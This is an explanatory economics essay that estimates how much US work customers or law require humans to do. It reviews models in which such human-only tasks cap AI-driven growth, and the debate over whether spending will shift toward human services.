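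A legislature could turn a duty to decide into a real limit by capping caseloads. If each planning official could decide at most 24 cases in an eight-hour day, each case would get an average of 20 minutes instead of 3, and the city would need about 33 officials for its 4,000 weekly cases instead of 5. Applicants or taxpayers would pay for the additional 28. The cap would guarantee work for those officials, but it would improve decisions only if officials caught errors in 20 minutes that they would miss in 3.

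## How much of the economy is human-only today?

No statistical agency measures human-only work. Official surveys sort jobs by industry and occupation, and don't record whether customers or the law require a person to do the work. Estimates for the United States range from about 1 percent of the economy to nearly a third of all jobs, mostly because people disagree about which jobs to count.

The natural common unit for comparing the estimates is the human-only share of all pay, because the automation share usually weights tasks by pay. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 155.5 million jobs in May 2025 with average pay of $69,770, or about $10.85 trillion a year in total.

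### Counting only performance

Trammell, writing for Forethought, uses the arts, entertainment and recreation industry as a guide to the size of human-intrinsic work. The industry is 1.1 percent of American GDP, slightly less than mining, and its wages are less than 0.6 percent of GDP. YCharts' *US GDP* gives the industry 1.2 percent in the third quarter of 2025, compared with a long-term average of 1.03 percent, and St. Louis Fed's *Value Added by Industry* puts its output at $331 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. With GDP at roughly $30 trillion, wages of 0.6 percent of GDP would be $180 billion, or 1.7 percent of all pay.

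Much of that money goes to people who don't perform, since the industry includes casinos, gyms and theme parks, and their cleaners and accountants. Actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and singers together hold about 114,000 of the jobs in the official survey, fewer than one in a thousand. In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell puts the share of spending that goes to human performers at approximately zero.

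The survey misses many performers, however, because it leaves out the self-employed. It counts about 49,000 musicians, singers, composers and music directors. The economist Adam Ozimek counts more than 200,000 musicians and composers in *AI and the Economics of the Human Touch*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank. Allowing for both errors, 1 percent of pay is a reasonable low estimate.

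### Counting the whole relational sector

Imas's estimate is far larger because he counts education, care, hospitality, therapy and various local services, which he says employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is 29 percent of the 170 million people employed in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026). Seven broad occupational groups in the May 2025 survey add up to almost the same total, and the survey also reports what these workers earn.

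| Occupational group | Jobs (millions) | Average pay | Share of all pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare practitioners and technicians | 9.8 | $108,700 | 9.8% |
| Education and libraries | 9.1 | $67,540 | 5.7% |
| Food preparation and serving | 13.7 | $37,150 | 4.7% |
| Healthcare support | 7.9 | $40,800 | 3.0% |
| Community and social service | 2.7 | $63,410 | 1.6% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | 2.0 | $79,790 | 1.5% |
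| Personal care and service | 3.3 | $41,070 | 1.2% |
| Total | 48.5 | $61,460 | 27.5% |

The groups account for 31 percent of the jobs in the survey but 27.5 percent of the pay, mainly because wages in restaurants and home care are low.

Many of these workers never meet a customer. The total includes about 4 million cooks, kitchen hands and dishwashers, 472,000 pharmacy technicians and 198,000 graphic designers. A diner may enjoy being served by a waiter without caring who or what washed the plates. Imas uses his figure to show that the relational sector is already large, which is a weaker claim than that customers would insist on a human in all 50 million jobs.

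### Counting what the public rules out

Friis and Riley found in a survey that Americans consider it morally repugnant to automate about 12 percent of occupations, even if AI were better and cheaper. A middle estimate can start from that figure, but it isn't necessarily 12 percent of jobs or pay, because occupations differ greatly in size. The United States has only 15,000 athletes but 3.4 million registered nurses.

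Market Design reproduces a list of the five occupations with the highest repugnance scores: clergy, childcare workers, marriage and family therapists, administrative law judges and athletes. SUFE Academic Newsletter's *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs* (2026), a reprint of a Harvard article, adds funeral directors and artists. In the official data, these seven occupations have about 711,000 jobs, nearly three quarters of them in childcare. They account for 0.5 percent of jobs but 0.3 percent of pay, because childcare workers earn about half the national average.

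That leaves more than 100 off-limits occupations to identify. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, they share caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. This suggests some likely candidates, and the human-only share of the economy depends mostly on whether a few very large occupations are among them.

| Occupations counted | Jobs (millions) | Share of all pay |
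|---|---|---|
| The seven named above | 0.7 | 0.3% |
| Plus home health and personal care aides, other judges, and the rest of the community and social service group (counsellors, social workers, religious workers, probation officers and similar jobs) | 7.6 | 3.3% |
| Plus registered nurses | 11.0 | 6.4% |
| Plus teachers from preschool to secondary school | 15.3 | 9.3% |

Only the first row follows from the named occupations. The others are guesses about what the public would rule out. Schoolteachers seem likely candidates, given how strongly people object to automating childcare. Nurses are a less certain case, since the Harvard article lists sports medicine physicians among the many occupations that people are merely reluctant to automate. The last row is therefore a fairly generous reading of the survey. It is close to the 12 percent of jobs that the off-limits occupations would account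 for if they were of average size.

### Splitting a teacher's week

The largest error in these estimates comes from counting whole jobs. A parent who wants a human teacher for their daughter may not mind if software plans the lessons and records attendance. Adding the teacher's entire salary to the human-only share includes hours of work for which the parent never insisted on a person.

Teachers spend at least 40 percent of their working time on instruction and roughly 20 percent on planning and preparation, according to most of the surveys in TNTP's *Teacher Time Use* (2025), a review of American research. The rest goes on paperwork, colleagues, parents, training and emotional support for pupils. The middle column below applies those proportions to a 40-hour week. The last column is illustrative, since nobody has measured how many of the hours depend on the teacher being human.

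| Activity | Hours | Hours where a person's presence is the point |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 16 | 12 |
| Planning and preparation | 8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 16 | 4 |
| Total | 40 | 16 |

The illustration assumes that software could take over a quarter of instruction, such as spelling drills, without anyone objecting. It also assumes that 4 of the remaining 16 hours go on things like comforting a pupil or talking to worried parents. On these assumptions, 40 percent of the job is human-only.

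For a similar split with entirely invented numbers, suppose a nurse works three 12-hour shifts a week. She spends 15 of the 36 hours comforting patients, explaining their treatment and helping them wash; 12 giving medicines and checking equipment; and 9 on records and handovers. If patients want a person only for the comforting, explaining and washing, about 42 percent of her job is human-only.

The share of a job that depends on human presence also reflects how employers organise the work. Across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, upper secondary teachers spend 43 percent of their working time teaching. The figure is below 32 percent in Japan and at least 61 percent in Scotland. If only teaching counted as human-only, the human-only share of a teacher's job would be about twice as large in Scotland as in Japan, though Scottish families' preference for human teachers is probably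 not twice as strong.

Workers would like to hand over some tasks. About half of teachers in OECD countries say excessive administrative work causes them stress, according to the OECD's *The demands of teaching*. *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025) surveyed workers about 844 separate tasks rather than whole jobs. In arts, design and media, where resistance to automation was notably strong, workers still wanted AI to automate 17 percent of the tasks.

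Handing over those hours doesn't necessarily reduce the number of teachers. A school could use the time to teach smaller classes, and each teacher would then spend more of the week with students. But the school would be paying for more human contact than parents get now. If it wanted only the present amount, 16 hours a week from each of 100 teachers, it could get that from 40 people doing this work full time.

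Laws can also require human hours that customers would be willing to give up, as California's minimum staffing rules for nurses do. If such rules covered every registered nurse in the country, human-only nursing would account for 3.2 percent of all pay.

### Preference, or no machine yet?

People's spending on human contact today doesn't show how much they prefer it, because they usually have no alternative. A hospital patient who needs help getting out of bed gets it from a nurse, even if he would be just as happy with a robot. Trammell argues that workers have kept a high share of income mainly because nobody could produce most goods and services without them. Once machines can do the work, some of the pay counted in all these estimates will turn out to have depended on the lack of an alternative to human workers.

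Ozimek tries to separate the two by looking at jobs that people still do long after a machine became available. Edwin Votey invented the player piano in 1895, yet hotels and bars still hire pianists. Tablets for ordering and paying at the table reached 125 Chili's restaurants in 2013, but the United States still has 1.9 million waiters. He takes this as evidence that customers value being served by a person, and notes that expensive restaurants are the least likely to use the tablets.

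The piano is a better example than the waiter. A tablet can't carry plates, clear a table or notice that a child has spilled a drink, so Ozimek goes too far when he calls the waiter's job fully automated on paper. Some restaurants may have kept their waiters because they needed someone to bring the food.

Even for music, the evidence is mixed. Ozimek says there are more musicians now than at any time since 1850. A reader replied that the number of musicians has grown about two and a half times since 1900 while the population has grown more than four and a half times, so there are about half as many musicians per person. Recorded music seems to have taken a large part of the market without eliminating live performance. If care and teaching followed the same pattern, a substantial part of today's spending on them would move to machines once good ones existed.

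### Work that nobody pays for

Estimates based on pay also leave out unpaid care for family and friends, which may be the largest body of human-only work. A father who looks after his own toddler adds nothing to any of the estimates, but if he took a job and paid a childcare worker $35,000, they would count the whole amount. Few parents would regard the childcare worker, let alone a machine, as a full replacement for themselves. The same is true of people who care for an elderly parent or sit with a dying friend.

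Leaving this work out makes sense when calculating economic growth, because GDP leaves it out too. But it also makes the estimates a poor guide to how much of people's lives will involve other people. A society could automate 99 percent of paid work while parents spent more time with their children than they do now.

The official survey also misses some paid work. It excludes household workers, such as nannies employed directly by families. Its sample comes from unemployment insurance records, and churches are mostly exempt from that insurance, which probably explains why its estimate of clergy nationwide is only 57,200.

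### A range for the growth calculations

The low estimate is 1 percent of pay, which needs no further adjustment. The middle estimate starts from the 9.3 percent of pay that goes to occupations the public would probably rule out automating. If 40 percent of the work in those occupations depends on a person's presence, as in the teacher's week, the human-only share is about 4 percent. The high estimate applies the same 40 percent to Imas's relational sector, which accounts for 26 percent of pay after removing cooks, kitchen hands and dishwashers, and gives a human-only share of about 10 percent.

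| Estimate | From the data | Judgment | Human-only share of pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Arts, entertainment and recreation: under 1.7% of pay | How much of it pays for performance | 1% |
| Middle | Pay in each occupation; seven named off-limits occupations | Which other occupations are off-limits; 40% of hours | 4% |
| High | Pay in seven occupational groups | Which groups are relational; 40% of hours | 10% |

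The range is for the United States at today's prices and incomes, and the share could rise or fall as people get richer. As a fraction of GDP, the wages involved would be a little over a third as large.

The estimates depend far more on the 40 percent figure than on any error in the wage data. If a person's presence were the point of 80 percent of a teacher's or nurse's hours, the middle estimate would be about 7 percent and the high one 21 percent. If patients and parents wanted a human for only four hours a week, the estimates would fall to about 1 and 3 percent.

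## How far can growth go if some tasks stay human?

A little human-only work could hold back a whole economy or hardly affect it, depending on how readily people accept more of other things instead. This reasoning comes from the economist William Baumol, who observed in 1967 that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while services that are hard to speed up take a growing share. Aghion, Jones and Jones apply this idea to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. They suggest that "what is essential and yet hard to improve" may limit growth, however good the economy becomes at everything else.

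### Deriving the ceiling

Aghion and colleagues treat GDP as a combination of many tasks, each done by either people or machines. They call this a "weak link" model because the scarcest tasks limit GDP. The simplest version gives every task the same weight and every pair of tasks the same elasticity of substitution, σ.

The arithmetic is easiest when σ is 0.5, because output is then the harmonic mean of the task quantities, or 1 divided by the average of their reciprocals. Suppose workers start evenly spread across the tasks and produce one unit of each, so output is 1. Machines then become able to do 95 percent of the tasks in unlimited quantities, while the other 5 percent stay human-only.

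Dividing 1 by an unlimited quantity gives zero, so the automated tasks add nothing to the average. All the workers move into the human-only tasks, which now get 20 times as much labour, and the quantity of each rises from 1 to 20. The average is 5 percent of 1/20, or 0.0025, so output is 1 ÷ 0.0025 = 400, and better machines can't raise it any further.

Much of this gain comes from workers moving to the human-only tasks. If everyone whose task was automated stopped working instead, there would still be only one unit of each human-only task. The average would be 0.05, and output would rise 20-fold rather than 400-fold.

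The same steps work for any human-only fraction β and any σ below 1. Instead of dividing 1 by each quantity, raise the quantity to the power −(1−σ)/σ. The automated tasks again add nothing, and the human-only tasks, at 1/β units each, add β^(1/σ). Raising that to the power −σ/(1−σ) gives the ceiling:

maximum output ÷ starting output = β^(−1/(1−σ))

If workers don't move, the exponent is −σ/(1−σ). The table shows how many times its starting level output could reach if they do move.

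| Human-only fraction of tasks | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 316 | 720 | 10,000 | 4.6 million |
| 5 percent | 42 | 72 | 400 | 22,000 |
| 10 percent | 18 | 27 | 100 | 2,200 |
| 20 percent | 7 | 10 | 25 | 214 |

In this starting economy, β is also the human-only share of pay, which in the United States is probably between 1 and 10 percent. If σ is 0.5, the ceiling is therefore between 100 and 10,000 times today's output. The elasticity, σ, matters at least as much as β. With 5 percent of tasks human-only, raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 multiplies the ceiling by 300.

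The assumption that everyone can move into human-only work fits some tasks better than others. With twenty times as many carers, patients could get twenty times as many hours of care. But chess has only one world champion, however many people play. For work that depends on holding a title or an office, the calculation that assumes no one moves is more realistic.

Output has no ceiling if σ is 1 or more. At exactly 1, with 5 percent of tasks human-only, each doubling of automated output raises total output by about 93 percent, no matter how many doublings came before. When σ is above 1, output could grow without limit even if people stopped doing the human-only tasks, because enough machine-made goods would make up for the loss.

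The ceiling also rises if β, the human-only fraction, falls. At σ = 0.5, halving β quadruples the ceiling. Aghion and colleagues describe an economy in which machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. If machines take over 1 percent of those tasks each year and σ is 0.5, output can grow by about 2 percent a year indefinitely. In their example, workers still receive around two thirds of income in the long run, although the fraction of tasks they do shrinks towards zero.

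### How long an explosion could last

A ceiling on the level of output still allows years of explosive growth, for which the usual threshold is 30 percent a year. At that rate, output would take about 23 years to rise 400-fold, compared with about 300 years at 2 percent. Even the 25-fold ceiling, with a fifth of all tasks human-only, leaves room for 12 years of growth at 30 percent.

These figures are upper limits, since growth would slow as the economy approached the ceiling. For a more realistic path, take the economy with 5 percent of tasks human-only and σ = 0.5. Suppose all workers have already moved to the human-only tasks, and machines initially match people's former output in every other task, then increase it by 50 percent a year.

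| Year | GDP growth that year | Output (before automation = 1) | Automated goods' share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 48 percent | 17 | 96 percent |
| 13 | 33 percent | 135 | 66 percent |
| 20 | 5 percent | 359 | 10 percent |
| 30 | 0.1 percent | 399 | 0.2 percent |

Growth stays above 30 percent for 13 years instead of 23. It then falls quickly, although the machines improve as fast in year 30 as in year 1.

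In practice, the ceiling wouldn't be completely fixed. A larger population would raise it, and so would anything that let each person serve more people without losing what buyers want from a human. Broadcasting, for example, lets two players in the world chess championship play for millions of viewers.

### The case that preferences won't block explosive growth

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines nine objections to the idea that AI could bring explosive growth. One is that people may want human therapists, teachers and chess players even when AI does the work better. If enough tasks are like this, human-only work would limit world output for as long as human buyers determine prices.

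To test this, they assume that consumers combine goods the way the weak-link model combines tasks, with an elasticity below 1. They show that GDP then rises in proportion to consumers' wellbeing, as that formula measures it, so a limit on one also limits the other. This leads to the same two formulas as before, one with workers moving into human-only tasks and one without.

Erdil and Besiroglu think it is realistic that people would value 5 to 10 percent of tasks only when a human does them, and that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.7. If workers move into those human-only tasks, output could still grow 1,000 to 10,000 times. At 30 percent growth a year, a 1,000-fold increase would take 26 years and a 10,000-fold increase would take 35.

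They also try assumptions they consider unreasonably pessimistic, with a quarter of all tasks human-only and an elasticity of one third. Output then rises eightfold. They say this would be explosive if it took less than a decade, but it would have to take less than eight years for growth to average 30 percent a year. That is fast for a change that requires most of the workforce to switch jobs, so under these assumptions preferences could plausibly prevent an explosion.

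Much therefore depends on the elasticity, and Erdil and Besiroglu offer little evidence that 0.7 describes consumers' tastes. Elsewhere in the paper they cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87, but it comes from studies of how easily the American economy replaces labour with capital. Those studies are weak evidence of how many extra gadgets would make up for losing live music. The paper's conclusion still holds at the bottom of that range, though. With 10 percent of tasks human-only and an elasticity of 0.45, output could rise 66-fold, enough for 16 years of growth at 30 percent a year.

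Their historical argument is weaker. They compare a 1,000- to 10,000-fold rise to the growth in world output since the Industrial Revolution, much of which came from automation. Anyone who had predicted slow growth because people prefer human work would have been wrong, so they advise scepticism about the same argument now. But conventional estimates put the rise in world output since 1800 closer to a hundredfold. People were also still doing much of the work throughout, so buyers seldom had to choose between a human and a machine that could do the whole job.

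They also reply that AI systems might come to own property and buy things for themselves, with no preference for things made by humans. They add that even if human tastes held GDP back, energy use, chip production and military strength could still grow explosively.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider it "very unlikely" that preferences for human producers will block explosive growth, which on their scale means a probability of 1 to 10 percent, and they call the objection "rather weak." They give regulation a higher chance of blocking it, 10 to 33 percent, and include laws that would bar AI from courtrooms or hospitals without human supervision. That estimate also covers limits on training AI, so it doesn't show what probability they would give to laws that reserve particular tasks for humans.

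### How weak are the weak links?

Charles Jones, who co-developed the weak-link model, is more cautious about growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes his remark that a desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user isn't 100 million times more productive. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that computers can invert a matrix almost instantly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert. He concludes that growth will speed up only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

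Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, quantify this argument with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3 between tasks, much lower than the 0.7 that Erdil and Besiroglu prefer. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labour are below 1, and Jones and Tonetti argue that the elasticity between tasks must be lower still. When machines get cheaper, firms can switch whole tasks from people to machines, so capital and labour look easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

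They also cite the fall in the share of income that American businesses pay for computers, from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this if σ were below 1.

With an elasticity of 0.3, even infinitely productive machines add surprisingly little to GDP if they do only some of the work. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if AI did all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, with infinite productivity, GDP would rise by less than a fifth. If machines did 95 percent of all tasks, their formula implies that GDP would rise to about 3.6 times its starting level, which is equivalent to only five years of growth at 30 percent a year.

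But these two calculations don't include displaced workers moving into the remaining tasks. If everyone moves into the last 5 percent of tasks, the ceiling is 72 times the starting level, and 30 percent growth could last 16 years. So an economist could accept the low elasticity and still expect explosive growth, if people can find useful things to do in the human-only sector.

Jones and Tonetti also simulate growth over time, and in these simulations workers move to other tasks as machines take over theirs. In one, machines keep improving relative to people as fast as they have across American business since 1950, and growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075. In the other, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and growth approaches 10 percent a year by 2040.

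Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with different assumptions about the last few tasks. If machines eventually do everything, growth explodes, and in the computer-industry simulation income becomes infinite before 2060. If 3 percent of tasks stay human forever, growth eventually falls to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which they assume people get better at their work.

In the simulation based on American business, however, these different endings make no visible difference for the next 75 years. Growth is slow during that time because machines can't yet do many tasks cheaply, including some that nobody particularly wants a human to do. The paper's examples of work likely to stay human for decades include rewiring a renovated building, but few customers would insist on a human electrician if a robot did it better. The simulation is therefore weak evidence that human-only tasks in particular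 will hold growth back this century.

Some critics think Jones and Tonetti have underestimated how quickly machines will take over tasks. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, somewhat higher than in the preliminary March version of their paper. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, mainly because he or she expects automation to happen sooner.

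Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that their model spreads innovation evenly over all tasks, whereas companies would have a strong incentive to direct research at whichever tasks were holding them back. He also suggests adding digital workers, whose numbers could grow much faster than the human workforce.

Both of Coey's suggestions would loosen a bottleneck that exists because machines aren't good enough yet. They wouldn't help much with human-only tasks, since research can't make a robot count as a juror and adding digital workers can't supply a human performance. His other proposal, that people and machines may do some bottleneck tasks together, is more relevant. Better machines would then make the people more productive, as when software takes over a therapist's notes.

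### Restrepo's economy without bottlenecks

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion to Baumol. He asks what happens in the long run if computing power can do all economically valuable work and grows without limit. He counts the energy and machines that computers control to do physical work as part of computing power.

His argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of work. He calls work a *bottleneck* if output can't grow forever unless the amount of that work, or the value of a little more of it, also grows without limit. He gives producing energy, advancing science and making decisions as possible examples. Work is *supplementary* if the economy can keep growing while both the amount of the work and its value stay within limits. He suggests arts and crafts, hospitality and judicial work as examples. People would miss these things if there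 were less of them, but he thinks they wouldn't regard the loss as a crisis.

Restrepo shows that machines eventually perform every bottleneck task, though people may also perform some of them. If only people did a bottleneck task, its quantity would stay fixed while everything else grew, and its value would rise until it justified using compute, however much the task required. People may remain the only ones doing some supplementary work, because its value never gets high enough to justify using compute.

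The cost of compute then caps wages, just as the cost of machine time limited the pay of the person stocking shelves. Wages stay positive because human work frees compute for other uses. But total pay stops growing, while the economy keeps growing with its stock of compute.

Labour's share of income therefore tends to zero. Suppose replacing all human workers would take 100 units of compute. If the economy has 100 units, workers can receive at most half of all income. If it has 9,900 units, they can receive at most 1 percent. Restrepo cites an estimate that compute could eventually exceed the capacity of all human brains by more than 20 orders of magnitude, which would reduce workers' share of income to almost nothing.

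People would not necessarily be poor as a result. He argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AI, because people could otherwise run their own economy without it. That argument assumes they could still get land, energy and other scarce resources, for which they might have to compete with the AI economy.

### What if a bottleneck is human-only?

Restrepo accepts that people may prefer a human therapist or nurse, but he assumes that enough compute can make up for the missing "human touch". He imagines an AI that matches the best therapists, knows its patient perfectly, never gets tired and is always available. He doubts that anyone would still insist on a human, or keep a sick child from a far better AI doctor. On this view, buyers' preferences increase the compute needed to replace people but never make replacing them impossible.

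This is persuasive for medical treatment, where patients mostly care about the outcome. It doesn't work for tasks that are defined as something a human does. Compute can't turn a match between two machines into a contest between two people, or a chatbot into a Catholic priest. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) make this point about athletes in *Discussion*, a published response to Restrepo's paper. Sport has value because of human struggle and achievement, so they find it hard to see what it would mean for compute to do an athlete's work.

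If a bottleneck task is reserved for humans, the premise that compute can do everything fails, and the limit on wages no longer holds. The outcome then depends on σ, which here is the elasticity of substitution between human-only work and everything else. The table assumes that the number of workers is fixed, that they have all moved into human-only work, and that this work requires only people.

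| Elasticity (σ) | Total output | Pay per hour | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Approaches a ceiling | Approaches a ceiling | Tends to 100 percent |
| Exactly 1 | Grows without limit | Grows as fast as output | Stays constant |
| Above 1 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit, but more slowly than output | Tends to zero |

Below 1, the result for labour's share is the reverse of Restrepo's. Machine-made goods become so abundant that people spend almost nothing on them, and nearly all income goes to people who do human-only work. Above 1, labour's share still tends to zero, but workers keep getting richer because compute can't replace them.

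The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss Restrepo's two categories in a podcast, *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Benzell equates bottlenecks with an elasticity of 1 or less, and supplementary work with one above 1. Restrepo's formal definition of a bottleneck is broader. With any constant elasticity, even one above 1, an extra hour of human-only work becomes more and more valuable as everything else grows, so the work still counts as a bottleneck. Work is supplementary only if there is a limit to what people would pay for it, however rich they became.

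Human-only work could well be supplementary in this sense. Restrepo's examples include hospitality, live performance and judging. If nobody would ever pay more than $1,000 for an evening with a string quartet, musicians' share of income would fall towards zero as the economy kept growing, even though no machine could replace them. The result for labour's share would then hold even if compute could not do all valuable work.

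Thompson and colleagues similarly suggest that AI doesn't have to do every task, only enough of them that expanding those tasks without limit would make output grow without limit. Their example is an economy in which no task is essential, so expanding any single task forever would be enough to sustain growth. This shows that growth could continue even if some work stayed human, but the example assumes there are no bottlenecks, so we can't use it to judge whether care or teaching would be one.

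Thompson and colleagues also question whether people's tastes would stay the same as incomes rose. Restrepo assumes that doubling the amount of everything doubles output, and he uses one formula for both production and what consumers value. They reply that people spend a larger share of their money on healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer. People may also have had enough of some goods, or want others mainly to rank above other people. Human-only services might therefore be supplementary at today's incomes and become a bottleneck at much higher ones, or the reverse.

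Benzell gives an example of a payment that only a human can receive. In Jewish tradition, parents redeem certain firstborn sons by giving five silver coins to a *kohen*, a member of the priestly family. Fradkin can easily imagine a virtual *kohen* collecting the money, but Benzell replies that a human rabbi decides whether that counts. Even if the rabbi always refuses, a fixed payment of five coins per child would become a negligible fraction of a growing economy unless silver became much more expensive.

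Benzell and Fradkin both doubt that labour's share will get very close to zero soon. Benzell sees a more than 90 percent chance that it falls drastically within a century of AGI, perhaps from 60 percent to between 5 and 20 percent, but a less than 10 percent chance that it falls below 1 percent.

### What GDP would show

All these arguments are about GDP, which can give a strange picture of an economy where output of some goods grows explosively and output of others doesn't. Trammell (2026) explains in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* that real GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all the goods people buy, weighted by each good's share of spending. Suppose automated output grows by 50 percent a year and human-only output doesn't grow at all.

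| Automated goods' share of spending | Calculation | GDP growth |
|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 0.95 × 50 + 0.05 × 0 | 47.5 percent |
| 10 percent | 0.10 × 50 + 0.90 × 0 | 5 percent |

The machines perform equally well in both rows. The economy that approached a 400-fold ceiling reached the first situation after about 7 years and the second after about 20. Someone looking only at GDP in year 20 might think the AI boom was nearly over, even though factory output was still growing 50% a year.

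Whether the lower figure is misleading depends on people's tastes. If everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same way whether rich or poor, slow GDP growth correctly shows that the extra machine-made goods benefit people little. Erdil and Besiroglu assume tastes of this kind when they treat GDP as a measure of wellbeing. But people's tastes differ, and people change what they buy as they get richer. Trammell shows that GDP can then have no relation to how well off people are.

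In one of his examples, an economy produces only food, and output grows by 5 percent a year. Then someone invents the string quartet. People have as much food as they would have had otherwise, plus music, so they are better off. But the supply of quartets grows by only 1 percent a year. As food becomes plentiful, people spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. If the quartets later disappeared, GDP would drop and end up lower than if nobody had invented them, even though people would have the same amount of food.

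An economy that invented many new human-only services might have slower measured growth than one that only made more gadgets, and still be a better place to live. Coey (2025) makes a related point in discussing Baumol's argument, which is that overall growth can stagnate while AI transforms large parts of the economy and greatly raises living standards. He therefore considers it more useful to ask how much productivity will rise in each industry.

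The weights also affect the measured size of the economy. In the example with the 400-fold ceiling, GDP in year 20 is 359 times its level before automation, because the weights change along with people's spending. A statistician who valued everything at the original prices would report a rise of more than 3,000 times. The second figure is a poor measure of how much people value the extra goods, but a better guide to electricity demand, pollution or the number of weapons a country could build.

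## Will spending shift toward human-made goods and services?

How much human-only work limits growth, and how much income it brings to workers, depends on what people buy as they get richer. Economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell disagreed about this in 2026. Imas expects spending to shift toward the relational sector, where the human provider is part of what people buy. Trammell built a simple model in which that happens, but he thinks nearly all spending will probably go to machine-made goods in the long run.

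### Imas's argument from past automation

Imas compares AI to the mechanisation of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now. Machines made farmers far more productive, but people can eat only so much, so food took up a smaller share of family budgets and workers moved to factories and then to services. Imas expects AI to make standardised goods in general cheap in the same way, and people to spend more on teachers, therapists, personal chefs and others whose presence they value.

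Spending can shift this way through prices or incomes. A price effect occurs if, for example, the price of furniture halves and a family buys only a little more, leaving it money for concerts. An income effect occurs even when prices stay the same. A family whose income doubles might buy 20 percent more food and three times as many concert tickets. Imas relies mainly on income effects, because they would favour the relational sector even if machines cut costs there as quickly as elsewhere.

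In *Structural Change with Long-run Income and Price Effects*, Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri (2021) estimated the size of each effect by fitting a model of demand to household data from the United States and India, and to post-war data from 39 countries. Many earlier models assumed that income's effect on tastes fades as people get richer, but this one lets it continue indefinitely.

Imas cites a finding by Comin and colleagues that income effects account for over 75 percent of past structural change. That figure comes from a 2019 draft of their paper. A 2020 draft gives over 73 percent, and the published abstract gives only "the bulk". The percentages are shares of the movement of workers between sectors that the model predicts, not of all the movement that took place. The drafts also mention a study by Timo Boppart in which supply and demand contributed about equally.

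A bigger problem for Imas is that the main estimates divide the economy into just agriculture, manufacturing and services. Services include nursing and live music, but also phone contracts and online banking, so growth in services doesn't show that people wanted more contact with other people.

Hubmer (2023), in *The Race Between Preferences and Technology*, used much finer categories. For hundreds of goods and services, he calculated how much of the price ends up as pay for workers anywhere in the supply chain. Richer households spend a larger fraction of their money on the labour-intensive ones. In a 2018 draft, Hubmer estimated that the labour content of spending was 6 to 8 percentage points higher for households at the 90th percentile of income than for those at the 10th.

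If nothing else changed, economic growth would therefore raise the labour share. But the American labour share was roughly stable until about 1980 and then fell. Hubmer argues that rising incomes at first offset the replacement of workers by machines. Equipment prices then began falling by about 6 percent a year instead of 3, and replacement outweighed the effect of rising incomes.

Hubmer's measure is closer than the share of services to what Imas needs, but it still counts work that buyers don't need a human to do, such as washing a restaurant's dishes.

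Imas also points to a 2022 survey of American households in which the richest fifth spent about 4.3 times as much overall as the poorest fifth. The ratio was much larger for dining out, entertainment and education. These categories have a strong human element, though some of the money pays for good locations and expensive equipment.

He concludes that labour's share of income may fall, but that demand for human work will keep it "substantial". He doesn't say how large a share would count as substantial. He also limits the argument to rich countries. Poorer countries that depend on exporting commodities might lose those sales and lack the incomes to support a large relational sector.

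### Can people ever have enough status?

Rich people can have enough food, and they might eventually have all the concerts and tutoring they want too. Imas thinks this is less likely because they partly want things that others can't have. He traces this idea to the French theorist René Girard and supports it with his own experiments on exclusivity. If ten families each employ a private tutor and then all hire a second, none has gained an advantage over the others, so each still has a reason to hire a third.

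Alfano and Maffettone (2025) also argue in *A world without work?* that technology need not reduce the demand for labour as long as people care about their social standing. If machines could supply everyone with free designer shoes, the shoes would no longer impress anyone. An afternoon with a personal tailor still might, because tailors' time would still be limited.

But people can show off with anything that is scarce and visible, such as a house on an unspoiled beach. Imas acknowledges that land, energy and computing power may also absorb a lot of income. Status competition could concentrate pay among a few people, because a family that wants to outdo its neighbours may bid for the city's most famous tutor rather than hire any other.

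### How a mild preference could be enough

Human work doesn't need status competition to take most of people's spending. In his essay for Forethought, Trammell imagines people who consume only two things, machine-made goods (K) and human services (L). Their wellbeing, or utility, is

u = 10(1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

where e is about 2.718. As machine-made goods become plentiful, the first part approaches 10 but never passes it. The second part can never pass 1. People can therefore live very well without any human services, which add at most a tenth as much to their wellbeing as machine-made goods can.

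The price people will pay for one more unit of something is proportional to the wellbeing it would add, which is 10e^(−K) for machine-made goods and e^(−L) for human services. Multiplying these by the quantities, K and L, gives relative spending. If each person gets one unit of human services, spending on them is always e^(−1), or about 0.37, while spending on machine-made goods is K × 10e^(−K).

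| Machine-made goods (K) | Value of one more unit | Spending on machine-made goods | Labour's share of spending |
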